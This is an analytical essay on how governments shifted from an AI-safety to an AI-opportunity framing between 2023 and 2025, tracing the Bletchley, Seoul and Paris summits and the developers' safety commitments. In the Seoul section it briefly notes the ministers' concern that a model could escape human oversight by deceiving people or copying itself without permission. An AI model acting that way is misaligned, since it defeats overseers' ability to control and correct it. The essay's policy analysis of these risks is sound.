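# How governments moved from AI safety to AI opportunity, 2023 to 2025

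## The change between 2023 and 2025 and its possible causes

In October 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that artificial intelligence (AI) could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme case, humanity might lose control of it. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told leaders at a summit in Paris in his *Remarks* (2025) that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

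The change was wider than a difference between the British and American governments, which could by itself explain the contrast between Sunak's and Vance's speeches. Mark Scott, writing from Paris in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), observed that policymakers' fears that AI would eventually destroy humanity had given way to a wish to gain from it economically. Many of the governments at the Paris summit had endorsed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" fifteen months earlier. Some observers approved of the change, including eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, which published an article calling the summit a success that brought clarity to the debate.

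Most of the argument concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Three summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, its Second World War codebreaking centre. Laura Caroli writes in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that attendance was limited to 100 people. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final text, according to a UK Government press release (2023).

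South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union (EU) signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministers' statement (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*). The meeting's title no longer included "safety", and the programme titled the leaders' session "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future" (UK Government, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit*).

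France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of signatories that includes 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or Britain.

None of these meetings could make law. The series has no treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Its most visible product is the non-binding declaration that governments endorse at the end of a summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), for instance, the signatories resolve to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, but a government that later loses interest breaks no legal obligation.

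The summits are still useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, lists three uses: governments share evidence, time their own announcements to coincide with the summits, and try to reach agreements with one another and with companies. As an example of the second, the US government issued its executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that the summits also put real pressure on developers, who promised at Seoul to present plans for managing risk by the Paris summit. Their assessment is friendly because they drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits.

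Velasco and colleagues also point out that each host shapes the agenda and the guest list, and can fit both to its own national interests and industry. Comparing Bletchley with Paris is therefore partly a comparison of Sunak's government with that of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Some of the difference between the two summits may come from differences between the hosts that existed all along.

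### What framing means

Framing is a speaker's choice of which aspect of a subject to put first, and therefore which problem to ask government to solve. The idea comes from the study of communication. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described it as selecting some parts of reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. A speaker can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four.

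Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two programmes in terms of how many people would die, so that the certain one meant 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it. Entman cautions, however, that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the audience, because people also bring their own settled ideas to what they hear.

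A safety framing presents AI primarily as a source of serious harm that governments must prevent, from fraud to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An opportunity framing presents AI primarily as a source of growth, better services and investment that governments must not miss. The competitiveness framing is a form of the opportunity framing in which the danger is falling behind other countries. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a pure example, in which American politics treats AI as a winner-takes-all race for economic and geopolitical supremacy.

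An invented speech shows how little the facts need to change. A minister stands up and says:

"A company abroad has built a model that takes an afternoon to find flaws in hospital software that our specialists took a month to find. The company's engineers cannot fully explain how it does this. Criminals will want it too, so I am setting up a team to test such models before they go on sale."

That is a safety framing, and the remedy is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. If the minister kept the first two sentences but replaced the third with "Our hospitals could be mending those flaws tonight, so I am giving every one of them the money to use it," the speech would be about opportunity. If the minister instead ended with "That company is not ours, and the next one will not be either unless we build the computing centres it needs," the speech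 would again warn of a danger, but the danger would be other countries' success and the remedy would be investment. All three endings are compatible with the same facts.

Government statements usually mix hope and fear. Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology in the same speech that warned of losing control, and the Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". Counting hopeful and fearful words would therefore give an unclear result. Entman objects to that method because it gives a passing remark the same weight as a central claim. A better test is to ask what the speaker wants done and what reason they give.

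### Words, names and acts

Officials can change how they talk about AI, rename their institutions, or change what those institutions do, and any of these can happen without the others. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African governments' AI policies, sorts official documents by tone into enthusiastic, instrumental and cautious, but warns that public framing does not necessarily reflect what governments carry out.

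Sunak's government described the risks of AI in strong terms but took only mild action. The prime minister quoted a warning about extinction, then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His government created an AI safety institute, a public body that tests frontier AI models and studies their risks, but passed no law on how developers build them. At the Paris summit, by contrast, many developers had done more on safety than their presentations showed. CSIS reports that they had kept the safety promises they made at Seoul, yet none of them presented that work at the event. They showed new products instead.

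Of the three, names are the easiest to change, but a new name is also the hardest change to interpret. Days after the Paris AI summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats this and the European Union's retreat from its planned AI Liability Directive, a law on compensation for harm caused by AI, as signs of the same trend. The retreat carries much more weight, because the directive would have given injured people legal help that they now do without, while the institute's new name doesn't show whether its staff still run the same tests.

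### Four explanations

Elections may explain the change. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Shivaram (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, presented Vance's position in Paris alongside Trump's criticism of the more cautious approach of his predecessor, Joe Biden. If this explanation is right, official language should change when new leaders take office, but not where the same leaders remain. France and the European Commission don't fit this pattern well, because Macron was president throughout and Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission in both 2023 and 2025. An election in one country could still put pressure on others, and Vance did warn foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. But in that case the European change should follow the American one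 and show signs of responding to it.

If international rivalry was the cause, the change should instead have followed events that suddenly showed a rival to be closer or further ahead than people thought. The obvious candidate is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. The change should also be sharpest where a government feels behind, so Paris and Brussels should have moved further than Washington. Vance's speech does not fit this prediction well, because he described the United States as the leader in AI. Rivalry can explain his tone only if fear of losing a lead affects governments much as fear of trailing does.

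Weak growth is a possible cause closely related to rivalry, because a government with a stagnant economy has more reason to worry about being left behind. DFRLab lists sluggish economies among the concerns that policymakers brought to Paris in 2025. But Sunak had already said in 2023 that countries across the western world were looking for ways to raise productivity. Since this pressure existed in both years, it cannot on its own explain why the speeches changed.

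The developers may have led the way. This explanation demands the most evidence: the companies must have changed their message first, officials must then have repeated it, ideally in the same distinctive terms, and there must have been contact through which it passed. Contact is easy to show. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met at Bletchley with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Sunak had said the week before that developers were giving Britain "privileged access to their models". He had also cited the developers' own warnings as a reason for governments to act. Companies were therefore already in contact with governments in 2023, when their message was partly about danger, so contact by itself cannot explain a turn towards opportunity.

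There is some evidence that technology leaders became more confident that technology can solve social problems. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scores 14 texts by seven technology executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025, for this confidence. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and the score of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rose sharply within 2024. But two texts per person are thin evidence of a trend, and the most sceptical texts in the collection also date from late 2023 onwards. One of the most enthusiastic texts, by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is about the Paris summit itself. It can hardly have inspired the summit's theme, which France had chosen long before.

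Finally, officials may have changed their tone because of what AI models did, rather than what companies said about them. If so, a serious cyberattack would bring back the safety framing even if developers were optimistic, and a tool that cleared a hospital's paperwork would make ministers hopeful even if developers were issuing warnings. Since the leading models reach many countries at about the same time, governments should also change their tone at about the same time. The weakness of this explanation is that the same experience can support opposite conclusions. Fifteen months without a catastrophe might reassure a minister, but Caroli, at CSIS, looked at much the same period and concluded that capabilities had grown enormously and the risks with them. Experience therefore counts as a cause only where there is evidence that officials responded to a particular event or test result.

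These causes can also work together. An election may bring in ministers who listen to different companies, and a shock from China may strengthen an argument by developers that officials had previously ignored.

### Why order in time does not settle it

The results of the 2024 British and American elections cannot explain why the summit in France was named the "AI Action Summit". The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) already mentions the summit by that name. Leaders signed the declaration on 21 May 2024, six weeks before Britain's general election and more than five months before the American one.

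The order of statements is poor evidence of what caused the change. Suppose a developer starts to write about national advantage in September and a president says the same in January. The developer may have persuaded the president, or both may have reacted to the same Chinese model. The developer may also have expected that president to win and written to please him, in which case the later speaker influenced the earlier text. Pérez-Urbina holds that the executives' language and its political setting influence each other. He does not claim to have measured any effect on society, and he allows that an author's tone may shift with the audience.

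Studying a change of framing within one government partly avoids the problem of comparing Bletchley with Paris, because the country, its industry, its place in the world and many of its officials stay the same. Britain's turn towards safety is one example. In July 2022, a Conservative government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The next year, a government of the same party hosted a summit on catastrophic harm. Between the two, the prime minister changed without a general election, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

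A leader who changed framing while in office would be the most informative case, because neither a domestic election nor a difference between national traditions could explain the change. The cause would have to be something that reached the government in the meantime, such as a rival's model, a new adviser, a test result or a visit from a developer. France comes close to such a case, since it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and hosted the Paris summit under the same president.

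## Britain in 2023: Sunak's warnings and the Bletchley Park summit

Britain's safety framing of AI in 2023 replaced an opportunity framing that the same government had adopted a few months earlier. In March, when Rishi Sunak's government released its first plan for AI, it mentioned existential risk only in passing. By late October, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak was quoting a warning about human extinction. There was no election or change of leader between the plan and the summit, as Sunak was prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024.

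### The white paper of March 2023

The plan was a white paper, a document in which a British government explains a policy before it legislates. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that Britain's exit from the European Union left it free to become an "AI superpower". She proposed no new law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields, and Parliament might later require them to consider the principles.

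The government does list hypothetical harms, such as a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, a lending tool that offers people different terms because of their race or gender, and hackers with little skill who use a language model to run phishing campaigns. Existential risk comes up much later, in a box about how officials should assess risk. There the government assigns a central unit to monitor "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) and AI's possible use in biological attacks. In the next paragraph, the government warns that a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

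The government chose to wait before making specific rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, calling such rules "premature" and arguing that they could stifle innovation. It raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, and President Biden's executive order placed a similar duty on American developers seven months later.

Officials therefore knew about existential risk before the events of the summer. Afterwards, ministers gave it more prominence and were willing to do more about it.

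### From the white paper to the summit announcement

The first public pressure came from outside the leading companies. At about the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Ritchie and colleagues list the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth among the signatories. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in a debate and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

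According to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023), Russell told The Times in mid-May that ministers still favoured a light-touch approach even though civil servants had also warned them of a possible existential threat. Russell had advised Downing Street, but this is only his account of what officials said. If he was right, ministers had heard the warning before the heads of the leading companies met Sunak.

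On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This is good evidence that these risks came up, but it doesn't show who raised them or how seriously each person took them. They also discussed voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering and possible international cooperation on safety and regulation. Sunak defended the March white paper as a way to unlock opportunities while reducing risks, so he had not abandoned his earlier policy.

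At the meeting, the three company heads also argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance, according to Ritchie and colleagues, who cite later reporting. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London, but it wanted to discuss ethical uses of AI and treated superintelligent machines as a distraction from more ordinary problems.

Six days after the meeting, all three men signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with Russell and several professors at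 Chinese universities, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

The statement attracted such different people partly because it recommends no policy. It could be signed by people who wanted governments to halt AI development as well as by those who wanted them to fund a few more researchers. The three company heads' signatures show that they were willing to speak publicly of extinction, but little about what they wanted governments to do.

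Sunak's advisers and colleagues were soon using similar language. His AI adviser, Matt Clifford, told a television interviewer that even the near-term risks were "pretty scary" (The Irish Times, *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). Clifford mentioned large cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, and put the idea that computers might surpass human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Two days later, Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that talk of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak, who had a reputation for being pro-technology.

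On 12 June, less than three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak told an audience of technology companies that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," he said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody had explained what the companies would share.

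The clearest sign of the new framing is the change in how the government described its £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. In the white paper, the government said the taskforce would build British capability and secure the benefits of the technology. When ministers announced the funding, they spoke of "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable models. In June, Sunak presented the same £100 million as proof that Britain was devoting more money to AI safety than any other government.

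Part of this was relabelling, and safety had been among the taskforce's aims from the start. But its work also changed. The government put Hogarth in charge. He had signed the call for a pause and had written about slowing the race to build artificial general intelligence. The government later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave his main speech on AI at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, a week before the summit. He began by describing an eye hospital that was using AI to predict heart attacks and strokes from pictures of patients' eyes. He said it would be easy to give a speech about such opportunities, but that the responsible thing to do was to address people's fears first.

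Sunak then listed dangers, roughly from the most familiar to the strangest. He began with weapons and terrorism, then moved to crimes such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He ended with loss of control over AI, which he placed among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". There he quoted the extinction statement in full and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts.

Sunak immediately added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk now, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that he did not "want to be alarmist". He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious if it did happen. This was essentially what the March white paper had called a "high impact but low probability" risk. The government had used that category to justify monitoring by a unit of officials, and Sunak used it in October to justify an international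 summit.

The papers that the government published with the speech made more cautious claims than a summary of the speech might suggest. *Frontier AI* acknowledged that some experts considered some of the risks overstated. Officials called the catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage reproduced in *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*. According to the government, the outside reviewers included both Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Sunak therefore had a reasonable basis for saying, as he did, that the danger was uncertain.

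Sunak justified acting despite the uncertainty by saying that leaders have a responsibility to take the risks seriously when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". He was now relying on the companies, whereas in June he had cited AI's "pioneers", a word that covers university scientists such as Hinton.

The argument is persuasive because people do not expect a manufacturer to say that its product might be catastrophic, and because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. But such a warning can help a company as well as hurt it. It can make the product seem extraordinarily powerful to investors and customers, and it may encourage rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small one cannot. The warnings may still be true and sincere, but a government needs other grounds for believing them. Sunak had some in the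 academic signatories and his own intelligence assessment.

But a few sentences later he said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations building it. He added that they did not always understand what their models might become able to do and were competing to build the best ones quickly, so governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

It is consistent to believe a company that admits a danger and doubt the same company when it certifies its own product as safe. But Sunak's scepticism applied only to testing. He did not ask whether developers were also poor judges of which dangers deserved most attention. The companies had not resisted outside testing. Three of them had promised access in June, and Sunak said many people working on AI would agree that companies should not be relied on to mark their own homework.

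Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to legislate: a general presumption in favour of innovation, and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. The second reason fits poorly with the rest of the speech, which treated the lack of understanding as a cause for alarm. His AI minister, Viscount Camrose, took a stricter line, telling PoliticsHome that policymakers should concentrate on "measurable, observable evidence" and should not regulate merely because they feared something might happen. The government was willing to spend money on an uncertain danger but wanted proof of harm before it would restrict a company.

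Most of the rest of the speech was about economic benefits. Sunak promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers, and praised Britain's taxes and visas for entrepreneurs. He said officials who used to prepare about 11 sets of papers for benefits tribunals in a week could now do the same work in under an hour. He also said AI might help deliver nuclear fusion, end hunger and treat dementia, and announced another £100 million for work on previously incurable diseases.

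Sunak connected this list to the warnings by claiming that "the future of AI is safe AI". He argued that if Britain led the world in safety, jobs and investment would follow, so he was offering safety partly as a way for Britain to compete. A later government that wanted to talk mainly about growth would find most of the material in this speech.

### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments published on the summit's first day, is milder than Sunak's speech and does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". In its best-known sentence, it warns that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", meaning it could come from people misusing AI or from systems that do not act as their makers intended. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier AI making disinformation worse.

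This wording had to suit governments as different as those of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, which are all on the list published by the UK Government. China was the hardest to include. Ritchie and colleagues report that some Conservatives opposed inviting it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. The softer language may have been necessary for such a broad agreement, but it also made the Declaration easier to sign for governments that did not intend to change anything.

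The commitments were modest. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, which they recognised might differ. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and encouraged them to be open about their plans for reducing harm. But they set no deadline, no limit on what a company could build and no procedure for checking whether it had behaved responsibly. Even when their focus on safety was strongest, the governments endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

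In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given at the end of the summit, Sunak (2023) claimed four achievements: the Declaration, an international scientific report chaired by Bengio, an agreement on testing, and a commitment to further summits. The testing agreement was the most concrete. Under it, "like-minded governments" and companies would work together to test new models before release, and Sunak wanted the British process to be ready for the models due the following year. Fewer countries accepted this agreement than signed the Declaration.

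The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced in the October speech, was to do Britain's testing. It was the first government body of its kind. The government created it by converting Hogarth's taskforce, so it had staff and money from the start. Its stated purpose, which Ritchie and colleagues quote, was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The United States set up its own institute at about the same time.

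The British institute soon impressed at least one of the companies whose models it tested. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but he found that the institute's staff began large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave them access to a model. Clark had an interest in good relations with the British government, but his description is specific and suggests that the institute could do real technical work. The institute's weakness was that its staff could test a model only if the company let them, because the government had passed no law requiring developers to cooperate.

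### The complaint that extreme risks crowded out present ones

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, was one of the coordinators. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) summarises their argument that the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, invited a few corporations to shape the rules behind closed doors, and concentrated on speculative dangers when AI was already causing harm.

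In his speech, Sunak praised the use of AI to catch people committing benefit fraud. Damini Satija of Amnesty International replied, in *Sunak’s AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology*, that he had ignored research showing that such systems often discriminate and that officials often misuse them. Sunak had treated losing control of a future machine as a risk, but he presented the government's existing use of AI as a benefit even though it might wrongly accuse poor people of fraud.

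The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) noted that employment was also missing from the formal agenda, although the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, discussed it in a speech she left Bletchley to give. Some scientists whose work the government had cited in its own discussion paper also objected to the premise, telling the Science Media Centre that fear of an existential threat diverted attention from genuine problems. They thought this fear drew heavily on reports of language models acquiring skills nobody had programmed, which their own research called into question.

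The government answered that it was dealing with both kinds of harm. Sunak had said in October that the new institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The Declaration calls fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". Ministers also told Parliament they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations before the summit.

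This answer was only partly convincing. The Declaration mentions bias and privacy, but its agenda for further work is about frontier AI, and for the other problems it mostly welcomes what existing organisations were already doing. The critics, though, had better evidence that extreme risks had dominated the summit than that this focus had weakened protection against present harms. The same British regulators remained responsible for discrimination and privacy. If those regulators were too weak, the cause was the March white paper, which the government wrote when it was giving little thought to extreme risk.

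Labour, then in opposition, criticised Sunak for doing too little. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, accepted the warnings but called Sunak an "inaction man" and asked why he would not impose binding requirements on AI companies. In February 2024 the government moved slightly towards Kyle's position. It predicted that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but said its existing approach was sufficient for now.

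### How much the developers decided

The case for the developers' influence rests on both the timing and Sunak's own statements. The three company heads discussed existential threats with him and argued that Britain could lead a summit. He announced one within three weeks, then publicly gave the developers' warnings as a reason to act, an unusually open acknowledgement of influence for a prime minister.

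ChatGPT alone cannot explain the change, because OpenAI released it four months before the government published its growth-minded white paper. The idea of dangerous AI was not enough either. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the United Nations that AI might bring "pink-eyed terminators" to cull the human race, but Ritchie and colleagues found that his speech did not immediately lead to any policy. The fear may have become more credible because GPT-4 had appeared, only weeks before the white paper, and because the people building such models had begun to share it.

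But Hinton, Bengio and Russell were giving the same warning as the developers, and Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely. Clifford was advising Sunak from inside government, and civil servants had apparently raised the alarm before the May meeting. The pause letter proposed a measure that would have directly constrained the leading companies. The developers themselves were divided, since Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. Sunak also had his own reasons to listen. Britain could not match American or Chinese spending on AI, but it could convene a summit, and it was looking for an international role after recently leaving the European Union.

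The evidence that the developers talked Sunak out of regulating them is even weaker. His government had decided against new legislation in March, before the Downing Street meeting, and had inherited that preference from Johnson's. Businesses had certainly encouraged it, and the government recorded in its white paper that industry "strongly supported" starting without legal duties. But this was the view of British industry in general, from small software firms upwards, and it had nothing to do with the risk of extinction.

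Developers had the most power over what Britain could do next. Academics and officials could give warnings as well as any company, and Sunak could have held a summit without Altman. But he had made testing the centre of his policy and ruled out a law, so he could test unreleased models only if the companies agreed.

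## The Seoul summit of May 2024

Britain still depended on the companies' consent when it co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. The two governments persuaded sixteen AI companies to promise in writing not to develop or release a model they could not make safe enough. Governments also put "innovation" and "inclusivity", meaning a fair sharing of AI's benefits within and between countries, alongside safety in their official texts. This made opportunity part of the summits' stated purpose at the same time as the companies' safety promises became more specific.

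### Who asked for a wider agenda

The request came mainly from South Korea. In April, the two host ministers already differed in emphasis in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, talked mostly about safety, while her Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for more cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion".

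South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had held this view since before Bletchley. In September 2023 his government announced a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles, including safety, innovation and solidarity. He joined the Bletchley summit by video and told the other leaders that everyone should have fair opportunities to innovate and an equal share of the benefits (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2023, *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit*). Opening the Seoul summit, he said he was hosting it "to expand the scope of our discussion" (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). His foreign minister, Cho Tae-yeol, afterwards credited South Korea with the three-part formula (The Asia Business Daily, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*).

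Britain accepted this willingly. In a newspaper article the day before the summit, Sunak and Yoon put innovation first among their three principles. They wrote that governments could promote it by investing in computing and research and by not overregulating startups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*. The headline quoted by The Japan Times (2024), "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom", was closer to the tone of the Bletchley summit. Sunak gave up little by agreeing to the wider agenda, because he had argued in October that leadership in safety would bring Britain jobs and investment. In his prepared remarks for the summit, he still called managing AI's risks "one of the most profound responsibilities" of governments, according to The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk, experts warn* (2024).

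Korean officials also wanted to keep safety on the agenda. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, said that the leaders would spend more of their session on risks and side effects (Asia News Network, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). He presented the additions as a way to balance the agenda, telling reporters that participants would also discuss how AI could contribute to humanity (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). But Yoon named milder risks in his opening remarks than Sunak had in his October speech. He mentioned a growing digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes, but not weapons or loss of control.

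### What the governments signed

The leaders met by video on 21 May and adopted the Seoul Declaration. Its signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In the text published by the UK Government, they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", which let them avoid ranking the three or deciding what to do when two conflict, for instance when a safety test would delay a useful product. They referred to a "broad range of risks" but did not use the word "catastrophic", which they had accepted at Bletchley.

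The leaders supported the creation of more AI safety institutes and, in an annex, agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, considered this one of the summit's most important results, because Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes of their own. They also saw some merit in the complaint that the new topics had diluted what made the first summit unusual.

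Ministers met in person the next day and signed a longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed it, along with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Seoul statement, although its officials took part in the ministers' discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session.

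The ministers were more worried than the leaders and more interested in business. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people without state backing to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. At Bletchley, governments had referred to problems of control only in general terms. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

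Under "innovation", the same ministers said they intended to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and to give startups and universities easier access to AI resources. They encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips. Under "inclusivity", they promised AI education and joint research with developing countries.

### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the hosts announced on 21 May, had sixteen signatories. Nine were American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai made these specific safety promises even though the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

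By the summit in France, each company had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks. According to AGORA's online copy of the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to include thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, monitor how close its models were to them, and give examples of intolerable situations.

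Suppose a company decides that none of its models may give a person without scientific training enough help to make a dangerous virus. Before releasing a new model, the company finds in testing that it can do this. The company may then train the model to refuse such requests, restrict who can use it, and test it again. If the remaining risk is below the threshold, the company may release the model. If no safeguard brings the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

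The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks was much more specific than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley. Readers could compare a company's framework with what it later did. The companies also promised to have both staff and outsiders search their models for severe dangers, and to protect unreleased models from theft.

The main weakness was that each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them, although Sunak had objected to companies marking their own homework. Governments were to contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies had to explain how outsiders helped to assess their models, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsider did. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

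The definition of frontier AI left another gap, because the promises covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. A company somewhat behind its rivals could argue that the promise to halt did not yet apply to it. The promises were also easiest to keep for the companies that were furthest ahead. Ritchie and colleagues note that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

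Recent experience also gave reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. His statement is one of more than twenty endorsements in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

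### Why the official aims widened as the promises became specific

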